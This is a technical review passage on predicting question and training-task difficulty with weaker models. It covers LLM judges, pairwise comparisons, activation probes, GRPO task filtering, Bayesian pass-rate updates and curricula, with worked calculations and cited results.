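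Giving the judge example questions of known difficulty may help. Netík and Martinková (2026), in *Response-Free Item Difficulty Modelling for Multiple-Choice Items with Fine-Tuned Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate English reading questions from Chinese exams. In pilot tests on 50 questions, the correlation between its ratings and the questions' difficulty for students ranged from 0.21, with five random examples in the prompt, to 0.46, with 20 examples spread evenly across the difficulty range. With the 20 examples, the correlation was 0.48 on the full set of 787 questions. A developer could likewise give the judge items that the target model has already attempted, with its pass rates, to indicate that the judge should rate difficulty for that model.

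### Pairwise comparisons

A judge that doesn't know what 60 out of 100 means may still be able to tell which of two questions is harder. The developer collects many such choices and fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a difficulty β:

P(judge calls i harder than j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j)).

*SynthRL* (2025) shows that this is a logistic curve in the difference β_i − β_j. It is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the solver.

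Suppose several judges compare each pair of items A, B and C 20 times in total. They call B harder than A 15 times, C harder than B 15 times, and C harder than A 18 times. Setting A's difficulty at 0 gives B a difficulty of 1.1 and C a difficulty of 2.2, which fits all three results exactly. The developer could have predicted from the first two results alone that judges would call C harder than A 90% of the time, so it doesn't need to compare every pair.

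These units describe the judges' choices, not anyone's success at solving the items. The gap of 1.1 between A and B means that judges pick B three times out of four, but a solver's odds of success need not be three times higher on A. Comparisons can therefore rank the items by difficulty, but they can't give the target's success rates.

*Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) proposed this method for problems that neither people nor models can yet solve, since it needs no answer key. The judges were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a set of competition problems, the scores correlated at 0.80 or more with human difficulty labels. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1.76 million comparisons, but 36 comparisons per problem gave nearly the same ranking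 as 200.

This is a strong result for human labels, but it does not show that a weak judge can rank problems it cannot solve, because the judges were among the best models of their time and the problems had known solutions. The two judges also agreed closely with each other, which could mean that both were right or that both relied on the same misleading cue.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, October 2026) compared judging with answering as ways to predict the difficulty of questions from two US licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. Six open-weight models rated each question directly and compared it with at least 40 others. They saw each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second question. Thirteen models, including those six, answered the questions. The table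 gives the highest correlation any single model achieved with the questions' difficulty for human examinees.

| Signal | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Probability given to the correct option | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Gemma 4 31B was the best judge on both exams and with both methods, ahead of two models with about 120 billion parameters. The choice of judge mattered much more than the number of comparisons. Most judges reached about 95% of their final correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per question, while Gemma 3 27B's correlation on the PANCE stayed at about 0.06 regardless of how many comparisons it made.

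Xiong and colleagues also combined the best signals with simple features such as question length. On held-out questions, the best combinations correlated at 0.45 and 0.49 with difficulty for examinees. Adding the answer signals to the comparisons helped, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger commercial model, did about as well as the best combinations (0.44 and 0.49).

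### Signals from an attempted answer

A model's attempt at a question contains more information than whether it was right. On a multiple-choice question, the developer can read off the probability the model gives to each option. Suppose it gives A 40%, B 35%, C 15% and D 10%, and B is correct. The model gets the question wrong, but it rated the correct option only five points below its top choice. Another model might give B only 1%. If each model always gives its most probable answer, both would have a pass rate of zero on this question, but the probabilities would still distinguish them.

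Computing the probability a model gives to the correct option requires an answer key. Difficulty can also be estimated without one, from the gap in probability between the top two options or from entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across all the options. Both measures fail when a model is confidently wrong, because the question then looks easy. This is a serious weakness for questions that no weaker model solves.

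In the medical study, some smaller models gave better answer signals than the largest ones. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, gave the best probability-based signals on the USMLE, and Llama 3.1 70B gave the best on the PANCE. This is probably because a model that answers nearly everything correctly provides little information about which questions are hard for people.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, tried to predict the difficulty of questions for other models. In their method, called Q-DAPS, Llama 3.3 70B sees a question and its correct answer, lists up to 20 wrong answers and rates the plausibility of each from 0 to 100. The researchers lower the ratings of answers with popular Wikipedia pages, then scale the ratings so that they add up to 1. With N wrong answers and scaled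 ratings p_i, the difficulty is

D = −Σ p_i log₂(p_i) / log₂(N).

This measure rates a question as harder when many wrong answers seem equally believable. Four equally plausible wrong answers give a difficulty of 1. If one has 85% of the plausibility and the other three have 5% each, the difficulty is 0.42. A question with a single very tempting wrong answer therefore gets a low score, even though that answer may be a trap.

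The researchers tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using answers from ten models of various sizes. They split each dataset at the median difficulty. The models' average accuracy was higher on the easier half by 0.75 to 1.09 standard deviations, where the standard deviation describes how much the models differ from each other. When the same Llama model rated difficulty directly, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.46 standard deviations.

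Rank correlations between difficulty and the number of models that solved a question were also high, from 0.62 to 0.96 in absolute value. However, Mozafari and colleagues first grouped questions by how many models had solved them and averaged the difficulty within each group, which hides disagreements about individual questions.

The method still worked without the correct answer, with gaps of 0.51 to 0.83. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the gaps were 0.25 to 0.55. A weak judge can therefore partly predict which questions other models will fail, but these averages do not show how well it predicts failures by the strongest of the ten models.

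### Predictors trained on text or activations

A developer can also train a predictor on items whose difficulty is already known. The predictor learns difficulty for whichever people or models the training labels describe, and errors in those labels limit its accuracy. Netík and Martinková trained a small language model on up to 23,000 reading questions that Gemini had labelled for difficulty. Gemini's labels correlated at only 0.48 with the questions' difficulty for students, so a predictor that reproduced them perfectly would have the same correlation.

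Other predictors use a model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a question. The developer records them before the model writes anything and fits a simple formula called a linear probe. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026), the probe is

P(hard) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are fitted to labelled questions, and σ converts the result into a probability.

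Probes can predict well how hard problems are for people. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models, using difficulty labels from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024). On problems from the AMC, a US maths contest, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with how hard the problems were for students. On GSM8K, where the labels came from other language models' answers, the best correlation was only 0.58. Model size made little difference there, with 0.55 for an 8B model and 0.58 for a 70B one. The lower correlation on GSM8K may partly reflect a narrower range of difficulty, not just the different source of labels.

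Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided this problem by using the same AMC problems for both kinds of label. The predictions of probes on Qwen2.5-Math models correlated at 0.85 to 0.87 with how hard the problems were for students, but at only 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Part of this drop could be noise, because they estimated each success rate from only five rollouts.

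In a second test, the researchers predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right. Linear probes were again less accurate when the model reasoned more, but a more flexible probe lost little accuracy. It may still be possible to predict from a model's activations whether it will answer correctly after long reasoning, though less easily.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) also used probes trained on trivia questions to predict models' own success. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, these probes did well on factual questions but much worse on GSM8K.

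### Predicting a stronger model's failures

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on weaker judges. They wanted to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly, so they trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model, the target, would succeed. Their main test used nine models, from GPT-OSS 20B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 14,469 questions from three benchmarks. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random question the target solved above a random one it failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

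| Source of the activations | AUC for Claude Opus 4.6 | AUC for GPT-5.4 | Average over nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The best predictor using only a numerical summary of the question's text averaged 0.81. Activations from Qwen3.5 35B therefore added useful information, those from GPT-OSS 20B added little, and those from Nemotron Nano did worse than the text summary. The predictors had different designs, so small differences between their scores mean little.

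One model's activations can be used to predict another model's success. Predicting GPT-OSS 20B's success from its own activations gave an AUC of 0.83, while using Qwen3.5 35B's activations gave 0.88. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that a language model trained on many models' past results predicted other models' correctness as well as it predicted its own.

These figures overstate how well the probes rank individual questions, because Varshney and colleagues pooled three benchmarks that differ widely in difficulty, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. If a target model passes 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another of the same size, a predictor that only recognises which benchmark each question came from would have an AUC of 0.81. Separate results for each benchmark would show how well the probes distinguish between questions within it.

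The probes also learned from the target's own results on thousands of questions. They can help a developer predict which new items an existing strong model will fail, but they don't show whether a weak model can predict the failures of a model that nobody has run yet. A developer could train probes on today's strongest model and apply them to its successor, but would have to assume that the two fail on similar items.

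Even with the target's results, it was hard to predict which questions one model would fail and another would solve. Of the questions, 52% were solved by all nine models and 13% by none. The full system, which chose a model for each question, was right only 1.2 percentage points more often than the best single model. Perfect choices would have gained about 7 points.

### Is judging easier than solving?

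A model can recognize that a question requires an obscure fact or a long calculation even if it doesn't know the answer. Comparing two questions is easiest when they differ a lot in difficulty. In the medical study, Gemma 4 31B picked the question that was harder for examinees in about 64% of comparisons, and in more than 80% when the gap was widest. Knowing the subject probably helps. MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training, judged difficulty better than Gemma 3 27B on both exams, though neither model got more than 58% of comparisons right.

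Judging can be as hard as solving when the difficulty depends on finding the right method. For example, it is easy to tell that 2⁶¹ + 1 is not prime, because 2 raised to any odd power, plus 1, is divisible by 3. There is no such shortcut for deciding whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime. A judge that misses the shortcut has no reason to rate the two problems differently. A weak judge will probably make this mistake most often on problems that a stronger model solves with a method the judge doesn't know.

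A judge that can't see what makes a problem hard may rely on the problem's topic or length instead. On the AMC problems, a predictor that used only word frequencies correlated at 0.72 to 0.74 with difficulty for students, not far below the activation probes. Words such as "logarithm" probably appear mostly in contests for older students. Word frequencies predicted models' own success less well. For GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, the correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the probe. Question length correlated at only 0.15 with difficulty for students. In three of the four datasets that Mozafari and colleagues used, models even did better on the questions that a standard readability formula rated as harder to read.

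Telling judges to ignore such features may not be enough. A second study from October 2026, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang), gave Claude Opus 5 exam questions along with their difficulty for human examinees and had it write guidelines for judging new ones. The guidelines for comparing questions gave little weight to length, the number of options or the presence of images. But guidelines did not consistently improve models' rankings of new questions, and they made judges comparing questions more sensitive to which one came first.

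Checking whether a judge gives the same answer when the two items in a pair are swapped can reveal unstable judgments, but it can't show whether stable ones are correct. Gemma 3 27B was consistent on more than 80% of pairs, yet only 53% to 56% of its judgments were right. A more useful check is whether, within a single topic, the judge's difficulty rankings match the target model's own results better than rankings based on length and word frequencies do.

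That check isn't possible for items that no current model solves, but a developer could test the method on older models. They would take problems that every model failed at some earlier date, have those models rank them by difficulty, and see whether later models solved the easier-ranked ones first. None of these studies did this, so there is still no direct evidence that weaker models can rank such items correctly.

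## Choosing training tasks for a stronger model

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a maths or coding problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Writing the solutions takes a lot of compute, and tasks that are too easy or too hard waste much of it. Many developers therefore measure difficulty first, sometimes with a weaker model because it costs less to run. Ranking the tasks by difficulty is usually not enough, because a task's usefulness depends on how often the model in training succeeds on it.

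### Tasks that produce no gradient

A common training method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes G attempts at a task, and attempt i earns a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then gives each attempt an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

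Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. With two successes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success has an advantage of 1.62 and each failure has one of −0.54.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out what follows. The gradient, which sets how training changes the model, is a sum over attempts:

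Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x),

where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y_i to task x. If every A_i is zero, so is the sum. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed. The rollouts cost as much as any others, but the model learns nothing from their rewards.

For a task with pass rate p, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

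In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) define a task's learnability as the chance that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures. With eight attempts, learnability is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 83% at 20% or 80%, 34% at 5% or 95%, and 8% at 1%. It changes little for pass rates near 50%, so a rough estimate of the pass rate is good enough there. Larger groups widen the range of useful pass rates. With 16 attempts, a task with a 5% pass rate has a learnability of 56%.

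Sha and colleagues also prove that the squared advantages of a mixed group add up to G − 1, whether one attempt succeeded or half did. By this measure, a task's difficulty affects how often it provides a training signal, but not how strong that signal is.

### The p(1 − p) bound

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, argue for medium difficulty in another way. They consider the ideal end point of training, a model that earns as much reward as possible minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. They then ask how far this ideal model is from the starting one on a given task. Using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, they give the lower bound

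D(starting model ‖ ideal model) ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²).

The numerator is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and zero at 0% or 100%. By this argument, tasks the model solves half the time offer the most room for improvement.

The supposed bound is an approximation that works when β is large. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact distance is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The approximation is far less accurate for the small penalties that developers use, such as the β = 0.04 in some of Sha and colleagues' runs. At that value, the exact distance is about 11.8 for a task with a 50% pass rate and 20.2 for one with a 10% pass rate. The harder task is further from its ideal solution, as expected, because the model still fails it most of the time. The better argument for tasks of medium difficulty is the practical one that they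 seldom produce a group with no gradient.

### Filtering once or throughout training

Bae and colleagues tested several filters on a 3B Qwen2.5 model that they had first trained on about 1,100 worked solutions. At each step of reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 maths problems. The table shows its average score on five maths benchmarks after this training. Its score beforehand was 20.2.

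| Problems kept | Model that measured difficulty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 26.3 |
| Pass rate 20–80%, fixed before training | The starting 3B model | 26.3 |
| Pass rate 20–80%, fixed before training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4 |
| Pass rate 20–80%, measured during training | The 3B model as it trained | 29.8 |
| Pass rate 30–70%, measured during training | The 3B model as it trained | 30.1 |

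The outside model was larger and stronger than the one in training, so the 28.4 result is not evidence that a weaker model's filter would work. The closest comparison is the filter based on the starting 3B model, which was weaker than the model it became through training. That filter did no better than using all the problems.

The likely reason is that the pass rates went out of date. When Bae and colleagues measured difficulty during training, the selected problems stayed at a pass rate of about 50% for the current model, but the starting model would have had lower and lower pass rates on later batches. The 7B model's pass rate on these problems was higher than the starting model's and lower than the finished model's. Problems of medium difficulty for the 7B model therefore suited a level of ability between the 3B model's early and late levels, which may be why the fixed filter based on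 the 7B model worked better.

These differences are small enough to warrant caution. A single problem on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the average by about 0.7. The 30.1 is also the best result from five thresholds. When the researchers also used the fixed pass rates to order the training batches, the 7B model's advantage over the starting model shrank to 1.1 points (27.8 against 26.7). Filtering during training helped a 7B model too, raising its average from 39.6 to 41.8.

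### The same tasks for a more capable model

The POLARIS problems were mostly hard for a 1.5B model and mostly easy for a 7B one. An and colleagues found that training on them improved the 1.5B model a lot but the 7B model only slightly, and the 7B model was soon earning an average reward above 0.7.

They then trained the 7B model on three versions of the collection, using its own eight rollouts per problem to measure difficulty. The first kept all 40,000 problems. The second dropped the problems the model solved in all eight rollouts, which left 26,000. The third dropped those it solved in more than four, which left 19,000. The 26,000-problem version gave consistently better results than the other two. ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* (2025) explains that a collection that is too easy or too hard fills the training batches with unproductive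 problems.

Bae and colleagues got a different result when they dropped only the problems that their 3B model always solved. Its average score was 24.2, below the 26.3 with no filter. The difference between the two models probably explains the disagreement. The POLARIS model always solved about a third of its problems, so dropping them avoided a lot of wasted training. The 3B model was much weaker, and removing only easy problems leaves such a model with a larger share of problems that it always fails.

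An and colleagues later built a set of 53,000 problems by dropping only those that the 7B model always solved. To train Qwen3-4B, which is smaller but more capable, they filtered this set again for that model, leaving 30,000 problems. Reusing the first filter was fairly safe, because a problem that the 7B model solves every time is unlikely to challenge a better model. The first filter also kept every problem that the 7B model never solved, so the better model could still try them.

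Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, removed both the easiest and the hardest problems from their training data. They first trained a 7B model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a public maths collection, and its rewards barely rose. The rewards rose significantly after the team kept only the problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. The team then used the same 7B model to filter the data for INTELLECT-2, which starts from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. The experiment therefore tested filtering by the trained model's own solve rates, whereas the INTELLECT-2 run used those of a weaker model.

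If QwQ-32B is 2 logits more able than the 7B model, it passes 51% to 88% of the time on problems that the 7B model passes 12.5% to 50% of the time. These problems are easier than intended but still useful. INTELLECT-2 made 16 attempts per problem, and even at a pass rate of 88%, 87% of these groups of 16 would contain at least one failure. If the gap were 4 logits, QwQ-32B would pass 89% to 98% of the time, and at 98% only a quarter of the groups would contain a failure.

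Jaghouar and colleagues reduced this problem by generating solutions at each step until they had a full batch of mixed groups. This keeps problems that are too easy out of the updates, but it requires extra rollouts. It also cannot restore hard problems that the 7B model's filter removed before training.

### Wasted rollouts and lost tasks

Keeping tasks that are too easy wastes some computation. Discarding tasks that a weak model never solved can be much worse, because it permanently removes the useful ones.

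Suppose the weak model makes eight attempts at each task and the target model is 2 logits more able. If all eight attempts succeed, the weak model's true pass rate is probably at least 69%, so the target's is probably at least 94%, and the team loses very little by dropping the task. If the team keeps it, the target will probably succeed on every attempt in its first round, and the team can drop the task then.

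Eight failures are much weaker evidence, because the target's pass rate could still be as high as 77%. A team that deletes these tasks never discovers its mistakes, since the target never attempts them. Suppose the tasks that the target passes 20% to 80% of the time are spread evenly in difficulty. Deleting every task that the weaker model fails on all eight attempts would remove about 37% of this group if the gap between the models is 2 logits, and about 83% if it is 4.

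Mistral, a French AI company, designed its filter to address this problem. *Magistral* (2025), the paper on its first reasoning model, describes how the team started with 699,000 maths problems and removed those that were incomplete or hard to check, leaving 501,000. An older model, Mistral Large 2, then attempted each problem 16 times, and the team removed those it never solved and those it solved too often. The team used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning.

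The team used the 24B model only to measure difficulty again. It made 16 attempts at every problem in the original collection, including those the first filter had removed. The team then dropped the easiest problems and those still unsolved, which left 38,000. According to the paper, filtering with Mistral Large 2 alone would probably have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable. The paper doesn't report how many problems the second pass recovered or how much they improved the final model. But the design is sound, because the first filter's mistakes affected only the 24B model, not the final training set.

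Some tasks that no model solves are faulty, which is a good reason not to keep them all. The Mistral team also removed problems on which most of the 24B model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. This filters out problems with wrong reference answers, but it can also remove good problems on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

Another approach is to use a weak model and a strong model together. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, did this for GURU, a collection of tasks in maths, code, science, logic, simulation and reading tables. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the weak model and a 30B Qwen3 model was the strong one, and each made 16 attempts at every task. The researchers removed a task if

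- the weak model solved it at least 15 times;
- the strong model never solved it; or
- the weak model solved it more often than the strong one did.

This and stricter rules for maths and science reduced the collection from about 210,000 tasks to 92,000. Science shrank the most, from 31,700 tasks to 3,600.

The first two rules use the most informative results from each model. The weak model's successes identify easy tasks, and the strong model's failures identify tasks that may be faulty or out of reach. No task is removed only because the weak model failed it. Cheng and colleagues used the collection to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models were probably weaker than the strong judge, so little was lost by dropping tasks the judge couldn't solve. A developer training a model stronger than the judge would lose more.

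The third rule, deleting tasks on which the weak model does better, is riskier. Cheng and colleagues found that the reference answer to such a task is often wrong, and the weak model may have memorised it. But the weak model can also do better by chance. If both models have a 50% chance of solving a task, the weak one will score higher in 43% of such comparisons, and the rule will delete a good task. Requiring a lead of several successes would avoid most of these errors.

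Filtering for difficulty can also lower a model's performance in other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7B model for 200 steps on either unfiltered maths problems or the harder, filtered ones. The filtered problems raised its scores on three maths benchmarks by 2.8 to 6.3 points. But its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, was 73.1, compared with 82.3 after training on the unfiltered problems. This fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that training gains shrink as the gap in difficulty grows. A team that wants a generally capable model may therefore want to keep some easier tasks.

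Even tasks that the target model cannot yet solve may be worth keeping. To find problems at the edge of a model's ability, Cai and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each one. In each round, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve. They trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to these problems, then applied GRPO to a wider set and measured difficulty again. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models could solve at least once in 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary GRPO had lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions gave the models new information, so better task selection doesn't explain the whole gain, but the result still supports setting unsolved tasks aside instead of deleting them.

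### Updating a weak model's pass rate

A team can use the weak model's pass rate as a first guess and correct it with a few of the target's rollouts. The usual tool is the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a pass rate with two numbers, α and β (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). α and β work like counts of earlier successes and failures, so the estimated pass rate is α / (α + β). Each new success adds 1 to α, and each new failure adds 1 to β.

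Sha and colleagues have the weak model make 16 attempts at each problem but count them as only about four, because the weak model is not the target. If the weak model succeeds twice, its pass rate is 12.5%, so α starts at 0.5 and β at 3.5. If the target then succeeds in three of four attempts, α becomes 3.5 and β becomes 4.5, and the estimated pass rate rises to 44%.

The estimate is still low because it started from the weak model's pass rate. If the team knows from other tasks that the target model is about 2 logits more able, it can shift the pass rate by that amount before making the estimate. Sha and colleagues don't make this adjustment, but it takes only one extra step.

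| Starting estimate | α and β at the start | Estimate before target rollouts | Estimate after 3 successes in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pass rate, unchanged | 0.5 and 3.5 | 12.5% | 44% |
| Weak pass rate, shifted by 2 logits | 2.1 and 1.9 | 51% | 63% |
| No weak model | 1 and 1 | 50% | 67% |

For this task, the shifted estimate is close to the one made without a weak model. But without a weak model, every task in the collection starts at 50%, so the team can't tell which ones to try first. The shifted rates let it start with tasks that are likely to be useful and leave those that the target probably always solves.

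Sha and colleagues tested their method by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the weak model. At each of 60 steps, they used the current estimates to choose the eight problems most likely to give mixed results. Averaged over three runs, 14% of the groups in the first ten steps had no gradient, compared with 20% for the same method without the weak model's results and 38% for random selection. Over 16 runs, adding the weak model's results reduced the number of these groups by 55%. The final accuracy was about the same, so the benefit was in efficiency.

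The size of the weak model hardly mattered. The share of early groups with no gradient was 11% with a 1.5B or 3B model and 10% with a 7B model. A small model may therefore be enough for a first guess, though each figure comes from only two runs.

This experiment also provides rare evidence on whether problems keep the same order of difficulty from one model to another. The 3B model's pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.62 with reference pass rates from 32 attempts per problem. Among the 76 problems most likely to give mixed results, the correlation was only 0.38. The weak model was therefore better at separating useful problems from those that were too hard or too easy than at ranking the useful ones.

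It also made serious mistakes on 21 of the 76 useful problems, scoring either 0% or 100% on each. Sha and colleagues start such a problem with an α or β of only 0.001, so they treat 16 failures as near proof that the target will fail too. The estimated chance of a mixed group is then about 0.1%, which puts the problem at the back of the queue. The target still attempted at least 14 of these 21 problems within 30 steps, because problems ahead of them became too easy. In a collection of 40,000 problems, the target might not reach them until the end of training.

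A less extreme starting point would help. If the team gave every problem one success and one failure before adding the weak model's results, 16 weak failures would give α = 1 and β = 5. The estimated pass rate would be 17%, and the chance of a mixed group in eight attempts would be 61%. The team could also reserve part of each batch for problems that the target has never attempted.

### Difficulty changes during training

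All these estimates go out of date as the target model improves. In POLARIS, most of the problems left after filtering were hard for the model at first, but most were easy by the end of training. An and colleagues therefore updated each problem's pass rate during training and, after each stage, removed problems with pass rates above 90%. The Mistral team also made its data harder as the model improved, by removing solved problems and bringing back difficult ones it had filtered out earlier.

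Training produces new evidence about difficulty at no extra cost, because the target has to attempt the tasks anyway. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, use it to predict pass rates before each step. They keep an α and β for every problem but gradually discount old results, because those came from an earlier version of the model. After a new group with s successes in k attempts,

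new α = λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + s,

new β = λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + (k − s),

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past to keep.

Suppose the model failed a problem 40 times early in training and has now solved it eight times out of eight. Starting from α = β = 1 and counting all results equally, the estimated pass rate is 18%. If λ = 0.5 and the 40 failures are now being discounted for the first time, the estimate is 30%, and another eight successes would raise it to 54%. Lowering λ makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier.

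At each step, Qu and colleagues draw a random value from every candidate problem's beta distribution and train on the problems whose values are closest to 50%. Because the draws are random, problems with uncertain pass rates are sometimes chosen. They compared this method with dynamic sampling, which generates solutions to many problems and keeps only the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. A 1.5B model averaged 51.8 on five maths benchmarks when trained using predicted pass rates, 52.0 with dynamic sampling and 48.6 with random selection. Dynamic sampling used 2.9 million rollouts, while the other two methods each used 737,000. Results for a 7B model were similar.

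Choosing problems using only the starting model's pass rates, without updating them, worked reasonably well early in training, but accuracy fell later. A weaker model's pass rates would probably go out of date even sooner, because they are already too low at the start.

Discounting treats all old results of the same age alike, even though some of the old solutions may still be typical of the current model. *DARE* (2026) corrects for this more directly by reweighting stored rollouts to account for the difference between the models that generated them and the current one.

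A curriculum can avoid most of this updating if it relies only on the order of the tasks. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, give each problem a permanent difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of 128 attempts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed. What changes during training is the target difficulty T, and the model trains on the problems whose scores are closest to it. After each step,

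new T = T + 50 × tanh(2 × (average reward − 0.5)),

kept within the range of the scores. If the model solves 70% of the current batch, T rises by 19 points. If it solves 30%, T falls by 19.

The scores don't have to match the target's failure rates. If a model solves half the problems with a score of 80, T will settle near 80. A weak model's scores could therefore work for a stronger model as long as roughly the same problems are harder for both. The curriculum would still include problems the weak model never solved, but they would all score 100, so they would come last and in no useful order. Shi and colleagues warn against using a judge that is too weak, because it would fail most problems and leave few differences in score to sort by.

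The experiment used two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on three collections of tasks with different mixes of difficulty. In all six cases, the moving target gave a higher final score than random selection, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The judge was larger than the first model and a maths-specialised relative of the second, so the experiment does not show that a weaker judge's ordering would be good enough.

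### When a fixed weak filter is worth its cost

Fixed filters that remove both easy and hard tasks have had mixed results, even when the pass rates come from the model about to be trained. Bae and colleagues found no gain from filtering by the starting model's pass rates. Shi and colleagues dropped problems that each model solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, and across their six cases the average final score was only 0.2 points higher than with no filter. Jaghouar and colleagues saw a clear improvement, but their 7B model had barely learned from the unfiltered data. A weak model's filter also selects the wrong range of difficulty for the stronger model.

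Filtering with a weaker model is easier to justify when it removes only easy tasks. The compute saved then depends on how much of the collection the target model will use. Suppose a 7B model makes eight attempts at each of 40,000 problems and solves 14,000 of the problems every time, as in POLARIS. If a 32B target makes 16 attempts per problem, skipping those 14,000 problems once saves 224,000 of its rollouts. If compute per token is proportional to model size and solutions are equally long, this equals about a million rollouts from the 7B model, compared with the 320,000 used for filtering.

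In a run that visits every problem once, the filter therefore saves about three times as much compute as it uses. If the run visits only about a third of the problems, the filter saves about as much as it uses. Repeat visits to a problem shouldn't count towards the saving, because by then the team has the target's own results on it. For a short run on a huge collection, measuring only as many problems as the target will need takes less compute.

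Measuring difficulty with a weak model saves more compute when the results are reused across training runs. In Sha and colleagues' experiment, the weak model wrote 4,000 solutions. Combining their method with dynamic sampling saved about 875 of the target's rollouts per run, or 10.6%, with no change in average accuracy on the main benchmark. If a rollout from the 3B model takes three-sevenths as much compute as one from the 7B model, the savings offset the initial measurement after about two runs. The method would therefore save compute overall for a team that tests many training settings on the same problems, but not for one that trains only once.

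Measuring pass rates before training helps less if the team already predicts them during training. Qu and colleagues started their predictions from measured pass rates instead of 50% for every problem. The model learned faster at first, but its final average was 51.7, against 51.8 without the measurements, and the total number of rollouts was 8% higher. Those pass rates came from the target model itself, so a weaker model's would probably help less, though they would take less compute to obtain.

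Tasks that the weak model never solved need a separate check, and a small sample is enough. If a team has set aside 10,000 of them, it can pick 200 at random and have the target attempt each one eight times, or 1,600 rollouts in all. If the target solves 40 of the 200 on some attempts but not all, then it could probably learn from about 2,000 of the 10,000, with a margin of error of roughly 550. The team can then decide whether to run the target on the rest, and can repeat the check with a new sample later in training.

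## Predicting a stronger model's score from a short test

Developers also use difficulty estimates to reduce the computing time that evaluation takes. Running one 176-billion-parameter model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, took 4,200 GPU hours, and a team may want scores for dozens of checkpoints and variants. If developers can use earlier models' answers to identify the most informative items, they may need to test a new model on only a few items.

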